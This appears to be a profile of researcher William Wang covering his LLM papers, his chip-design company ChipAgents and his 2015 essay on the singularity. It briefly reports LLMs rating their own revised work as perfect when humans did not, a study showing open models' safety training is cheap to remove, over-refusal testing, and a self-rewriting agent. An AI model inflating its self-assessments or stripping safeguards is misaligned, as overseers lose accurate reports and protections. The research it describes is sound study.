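A paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, asked how much of an LLM's ability comes from repeating patterns in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They paired related phrases from questions and answers, and counted how often each pair appeared together in that text:

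P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both / occurrences of the question phrase

They then measured how closely the ranking of these frequencies matched that of the model's probabilities. A strong match counts as memorization, even if the model never repeats a passage word for word.

The match was strongest for trivia questions, where it grew with model size. It weakened with model size on a broad exam of 57 subjects, and the team found no significant match for translation or math problems. When translating, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appear together in the training text.

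The finding for trivia is convincing, since a model can only recall a fact that appeared in its training data. The evidence on math is weaker because the team defines generalization as the opposite of memorization, so a model that guessed at random would also seem to generalize. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the math problems. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites the result but calls the trade-off between memorization and generalization an open question.

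### Models that judge their own work

Many systems ask an LLM to criticize its answer and then improve it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* (also known as *Perils of Self-Feedback*) that this can fail because LLMs favor their own output. They tested six models on translation, writing and math, measuring bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own work and the true score. The gap generally grew with each round of revision. GPT-4, for example, mistranslated a Yoruba sentence about diabetic mice and at first scored the result −11, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions it scored its translation 0, but the human score was still −11. Revision did make the translations more fluent. A larger model was less prone to the bias, and accurate outside feedback led to real improvement. However, that feedback came from a program that could see a correct translation,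 which users rarely have. The human check of bias was small, with one student rating 50 examples from each of two rounds.

Software offers a better source of outside feedback, because a program can run tests. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, also at ICLR 2025, used this in an agent that fixes bugs. Most such agents worked in a straight line at the time, so an early mistake could ruin the whole attempt. This one builds a tree of partial attempts and can return to any earlier version of the code. It continues from the option with the highest value of:

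V + C√(ln N / n) + αe^(−β(d−1)) − γ√d

V is an LLM's estimate of how promising the option is. N is the number of visits to the current state and n is the number of times the agent has tried this option, so the next term favors options it has tried less often. d is the depth in the tree. The last two terms lead the agent to try many approaches early on and to avoid pursuing any one too far. C, α, β and γ are constants.

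The LLM that estimates V also explains its score in writing, and the agent reads the explanation when it returns to that point. In one case, the agent had stopped after its tests passed. The written feedback identified missing tests, and when the agent added them, they failed, which led it to the right fix. At the end, several LLMs debate up to five candidate fixes. When these included a correct fix, the debate picked it 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the estimates alone.

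The test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source projects.

| Model | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13.6% | 17.7% |

Antoniades and colleagues report an average improvement of 23%, but they divide each gain by the new score. The usual method, dividing by the old score, gives about 30%. The search also uses far more computing, with up to 100 rounds per problem, so some of the gain may come simply from making more attempts.

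These scores are now out of date. The best models of late 2026 can often complete programming work that would take an experienced developer a full day or longer.

### Other work from 2025

In several 2025 papers, the group looked for weaknesses in the models of the time, though many of those weaknesses have probably shrunk since. RuleArena tested whether LLMs could apply real rules on airline baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes. The models often confused similar rules or made arithmetic mistakes, and did much better with outside tools for math and logic. InductionBench tested whether models could infer a rule from data, and even the strongest struggled with the simplest class of rules. In another test, adding irrelevant details to math problems led models to choose the wrong steps and to miscalculate. Training them on problems with strong distractions helped.

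The group also worked on agents. Gödel Agent can rewrite its own code, including the part that controls how it improves, and outperformed hand-built agents on several tasks. In debates between LLMs, a confident but wrong model can mislead the others, so DebUnc gives each model a measure of how certain the others are.

Wang co-wrote a 2024 study showing that defeating the safety training of open LLMs, which anyone can download, takes few resources. A 2025 project on models that refuse harmless requests collected 450,000 test prompts based on the behavior of 25 models.

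In another 2025 study, human raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels. When the texts had labels, the raters strongly preferred those labeled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

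## What does his company do, and what has he said about the risks of AI?

Wang founded ChipAgents in 2024 to build AI agents that help engineers design computer chips and find mistakes in the designs. The company also goes by Alpha Design AI, as in *CEO Interview with Dr. William Wang of Alpha Design AI* (Nenni, 2025). In 2015, while still a student, he published an essay telling Chinese readers not to worry about superintelligent machines. His later public statements about AI's risks mostly concern bias, energy use and jobs.

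### Why chips take so long to check

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and check that the designs are correct. A handful of companies have long dominated the market, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*. Engineers usually describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code specifies how data moves between small stores, called registers, at each tick of the chip's clock. Engineers call this level of description the register transfer level, or RTL. Other programs then turn the code into a layout of transistors.

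A chipmaker that finds a bug after manufacturing may have to make the chip again, whereas a software company can release an update, so chip engineers try to catch every serious mistake beforehand. They cannot test every input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs per second. Most circuits are even harder to test because their output also depends on earlier inputs.

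Engineers therefore simulate selected cases. They write a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks the results. When a test fails, they search waveforms, which are charts of the circuit's signals over time, for the point where something first went wrong. Co Ting Keh, Scheller and Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners, which invested in the company, estimate in *Meet the founder and CEO of ChipAgents* that design and verification together take 60–80% of a chip's development time. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the normal design cycle at 18 to 24 months.

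### What the agents do

Wang told Co Ting Keh and colleagues that the agents read a chip's specification, reason about whether the design is correct, and generate tests or proofs.

Suppose one part of a chip sends packets of data to another through a buffer, and a counter records how many packets are waiting. An engineer writes: "If a packet arrives, add one. Otherwise, if a packet leaves, subtract one." The code fails when one packet arrives and another leaves on the same clock tick.

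| Tick | What happens | Packets waiting | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One arrives | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | One arrives and one leaves | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | One leaves | 0 | 1 |

The buffer is now empty, but the counter reads 1, so the next part of the chip will try to read a packet that does not exist. An engineer might notice only corrupted data thousands of ticks later and have to work backwards.

An agent would start from the specification and write an assertion, a statement that must always be true. Here the assertion is that the counter equals arrivals minus departures. In a simulation with many mixtures of arrivals and departures, the assertion would fail at tick 2, where the error begins. The agent would compare the waveform with the code, trace the fault to the word "otherwise", correct it and run the tests again. It could also give the assertion to a formal verification tool, which tries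 to prove that no sequence of inputs can make it false.

In a February 2026 press release, ChipAgents (2026) reported 100% "code and functional coverage" on customers' projects. Code coverage is the share of the code the tests have run. One arrival followed by one departure runs both lines of the faulty counter, so the tests could reach 100% code coverage and still miss the bug. Functional coverage is the share of listed situations the tests have produced, so it helps only if the list includes the right situations.

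An agent could also misread the specification, then write both a faulty circuit and a test that the circuit passes. Wang expects engineers to spend less time writing code and tests and more time directing agents and checking their work, so catching such mistakes would be a large part of the job.

Wang traces the company back to his thesis, describing ProPPR as theorem proving whose running time did not depend on database size. The connection is real but loose, because ProPPR searched for proofs and used them to rank uncertain answers, whereas a rule about a chip's counter has to hold every time.

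In October 2026 ChipAgents and Nvidia released a benchmark for AI chip design. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The test was deliberately difficult, so the low score is weak evidence of how agents handle routine work, but it suggests that they still need engineers for the hardest parts. ChipAgents also sells a product in this field, so it has an interest in how people interpret the scores.

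### Money and customers

ChipAgents announced three funding rounds in ten months. The figures below come from the company, mostly as reported in the Pacific Coast Business Times articles *Santa Barbara AI firm raises $21M in Series A* (2025) and *ChipAgents keeps venture capital dollars flowing* (2026).

| Date | Round | Reported total | Companies using the product | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
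| October 2025 | $21 million | $24 million | 50 | About 25 |
| February 2026 | $50 million | $74 million | 80 | 46 |
| July 2026 | $60 million | $134 million | More than 120 | Not stated |

The three rounds add up to $131 million. The other $3 million must have come earlier, because SiliconANGLE's *ChipAgents scores $21M to transform semiconductor design with agentic AI* (2025) gives a total of $24 million after the first round, which raised $21 million. Bessemer led the first round, and Matter Venture Partners, which is backed by the chip manufacturer TSMC, led the second. B Capital joined the third.

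The company said in February that its annual recurring revenue had grown 140-fold in a year, and in July that it had grown sixfold in six months, but it gave no dollar amounts. For a company founded in 2024, a 140-fold rise could mean going from $50,000 to $7 million, which would be impressive but small compared with the money it has raised. The customer numbers are also hard to interpret, because a small trial and a large deployment would each count as one customer. Wang told Nenni (2026), in *2026 Outlook with William Wang of ChipAgents.ai*, that customers usually start with a trial, and that one had expanded to hundreds of engineers.

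ChipAgents also reports that its agents write assertions 240 times faster than before. If a team spends 10 of every 100 hours on that task, the agents would cut those 10 hours to two and a half minutes, but the whole job would still take just over 90 hours. The company's claim that whole verification cycles are much shorter is therefore more important, but the company gave no figure for it.

On October 26, 2026, the chip company Rambus announced that it would use the product company-wide. The two firms plan to combine Rambus's chip expertise with ChipAgents' agents to make customers' design work faster and better. Rambus also invested in ChipAgents, but the announcement, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Rambus and ChipAgents Collaborate to Accelerate Chip Design with Agentic AI*, did not give the amount. In November, *ChipAgents Collaborates with Renesas in AI-Native Chip Design* (2026) announced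 a collaboration with the Japanese chipmaker Renesas.

Company-wide adoption is better evidence than a trial, although Rambus now has a financial reason to praise the product. Micron and MediaTek are also both investors and customers.

The established firms are responding. Synopsys, one of the largest EDA companies, introduced seven chip design agents in September 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). ChipAgents' product works inside the EDA tools that engineers already use, so it now competes with a company that makes some of those tools. 虎嗅网 argues that companies like ChipAgents become hard to replace once they learn a customer's methods, but that they grow slowly at first and face competition from the developers of the AI models.

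### Is he still a professor?

Wang holds both posts, but he was on leave from UCSB in October 2025, according to Pacific Coast Business Times. He was dividing his time between Santa Barbara and the Bay Area, where ChipAgents was opening its new headquarters in Santa Clara. The company kept its research office in Goleta, near the university.

In January 2026 he told Nenni that he was "also a professor", and SEMICON Taiwan's September biography, *Prof. William Wang*, lists his chair beside his company title. Professors normally keep their titles while on leave, so both accounts are consistent with his being on leave. It is unclear whether the leave has ended.

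He had already worked in industry while at the university. His slides for a 2025 tutorial, *How Agentic AI is Reinventing Chip Design and Verification* (Wang, 2025), list work from 2022 to 2024 on Bedrock and Q, two Amazon AI products.

### The 2015 essay

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a long article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A Chinese translation spread widely on WeChat the next month. In June, Wang (2015) replied with *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. The full title includes the question of whether the theory is science or junk science.

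The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and transform society. Wang attributes the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil set the date at 2045.

Wang first argues that singularity theory is not a scientific theory. He uses the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a theory as a well-supported explanation of some part of the natural world that draws on facts, laws and tested hypotheses. He says singularity theory has no precise mathematical statement, measurable test or repeatable experiment. He also objects that Urban's charts were drawn by hand and were not based on real data.

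He is right that a drawing of a steep curve proves nothing, but a forecast can deserve attention without being a scientific theory. "A serious pandemic is likely within 50 years" is not a theory either, but it is a good reason to stockpile masks. The idea can also be tested, at least partly, because Vinge and Kurzweil gave dates. Vinge's date passed in 2023, and his forecast looks wrong or at least early.

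Wang next argues that mainstream AI researchers had never accepted the theory, and that it had produced no useful technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book. That was a fair description of the singularity as Kurzweil presented it, but whether an idea produces technology is a poor test of a warning. The worry about superintelligence also had other sources, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, whom Wang does not mention. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Urban drew on heavily, argued that a very capable system could be dangerous if its goals differed from ours, regardless of when it was built. Russell, coauthor of a leading AI textbook, had also warned publicly about the danger.

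Wang spends much of the essay attacking Kurzweil. He searched the main AI association's database and found no papers by Kurzweil. He also disputes Kurzweil's part in inventing speech technology, crediting others, including Wang's former adviser Alan W Black, and points out that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity supplements. He repeats a 2010 CBS article's list of junk science tactics, such as exploiting fear and relying on famous names.

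This part is unfair to Kurzweil, who introduced a reading machine for blind people in 1976 and later received the US National Medal of Technology. Wang leaves readers to look into the reading machine themselves. A person who sells supplements can still be right about computers. Kurzweil's reputation would matter most to someone who believed the forecast on his word alone, as some of Urban's readers probably did.

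The essay's strongest evidence is its account of what AI could do in 2015. Speech recognition often failed for children, older people and speakers with strong regional accents. Translation from Chinese or Arabic into English was poor. One picture shows an English sign that reads "translate server error", apparently because someone mistook the error message for the translation. Deep learning had improved speech and image recognition, but Wang saw no breakthrough in reasoning with knowledge, logic, planning or robotics. He quotes Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon asking what "bought" means to a computer in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car".

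This was a reasonable account by someone who worked on reasoning, but little of it describes AI now. AlphaGo, which combined deep learning with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol nine months later. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A chatbot can explain what "bought" means in that sentence, although people still argue about whether it understands. Wang's company now sells agents that reason about logic and plan their work. His description is probably still most accurate for robotics.

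Wang concludes that there is "no need at all to worry" about human safety. He ends with a joke from Justine Cassell, another of his former advisers, that the robots' batteries will run out in 20 minutes.

The weakness of AI in 2015 would have been a good reason for confidence about later AI if progress were certain to be slow, but Wang does not argue that it was. He says that deep learning owed its gains to more data and larger models, but does not ask how much further the same approach might go. The only period he gives is the next ten years. Machines had not surpassed people at everything or wiped them out by June 2025, so he was right about that decade, but his evidence is much less reassuring about the next one.

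He also responds to the charge that AI researchers ignore society, citing studies of privacy, law and economics and a 100-year study of AI that Eric Horvitz had started at Stanford. One of the citations is to Wang's own statistical analysis of old court opinions, which has little to do with AI's effects. Horvitz, who later sat on Wang's thesis committee, had listed losing control of AI systems among the topics in his founding memo for the 100-year study.

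### Responsible AI

After he moved to Santa Barbara, Wang spoke mainly about problems with AI systems already in use. The center he opened with the 2019 summit addressed many of these, including fairness and privacy. On January 25, 2022, he was due to give a public talk at the UCSB library, linked to Ted Chiang's story collection *Exhalation*. The notice in the Santa Barbara Independent, *What is Responsible AI?*, said the talk would cover the history of recent advances, fairness, bias, transparency and the energy that AI uses. It described AI as a source of both economic growth and "perils".

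These concerns are consistent with the 2015 essay. A hiring program can treat applicants unfairly without being close to human intelligence, so a person can take such harms seriously and still think superintelligence is a distraction. The notice does not show whether Wang still thought so.

He has also spoken to officials. According to his February 2025 CV, he gave a talk on the past, present and future of AI at the California State Capitol in June 2018. For 2023 the CV lists three federal briefings: one for the White House science office, one for the Senate Commerce Committee and one that the University of California held at the US Capitol. The 2024 entry is a university event, an AI congress at UCLA. The CV does not include what he told any of these audiences, so the briefings don't show which policies he favored, if any.

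His CV also lists more than 30 press items, whose titles are mostly about particular technologies, such as Siri, fake news detection and a network of automated accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, he appeared in a Chinese news story whose headline said that scientists were not surprised. The list still included the singularity essay in 2025, so he had not disowned it, though academics often keep old publications on a CV.

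### What he has said since 2025

Wang's recent interviews are mostly about his company, and the risk that comes up is job loss. In October 2025 he told Pacific Coast Business Times that ChipAgents aimed to free engineers for more creative work, not to replace them. When Co Ting Keh and colleagues asked about common misconceptions about AI, he named the idea that it would replace engineers. He wanted to make each engineer ten times as productive, and perhaps eventually a hundred times.

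If engineers become ten times as productive, the industry will need as many of them only if demand for design work also grows tenfold. Demand might grow a lot, because cheaper design would let more companies order their own chips. Skilled engineers are also scarce, and 虎嗅网's article reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire people who know advanced EDA tools. But Wang is selling his product to both engineers and their employers, and his descriptions of it have become bolder. In February 2026 he called the agents a "workforce" that takes ownership of its work, while still predicting that people and AI would work together in teams. He also said they let small teams operate like much larger ones, which an employer could take as a reason to hire fewer people.

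He has said he also wants to use measurements from finished chips to improve the next designs, so that the whole system keeps improving itself. The Huxiu article describes AI chip design as part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Faster chips make it possible to train better models, which can then help design faster chips. Such a loop is central to many arguments for a singularity, but Wang was describing a product plan and did not discuss where the loop might lead.

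In his 2025 and 2026 interviews with Bessemer, Nenni and Pacific Coast Business Times, Wang gave no view on superintelligence, AI regulation or whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He may have discussed these subjects on Twitter or Weibo, where he has more than 170,000 followers, according to his CV.
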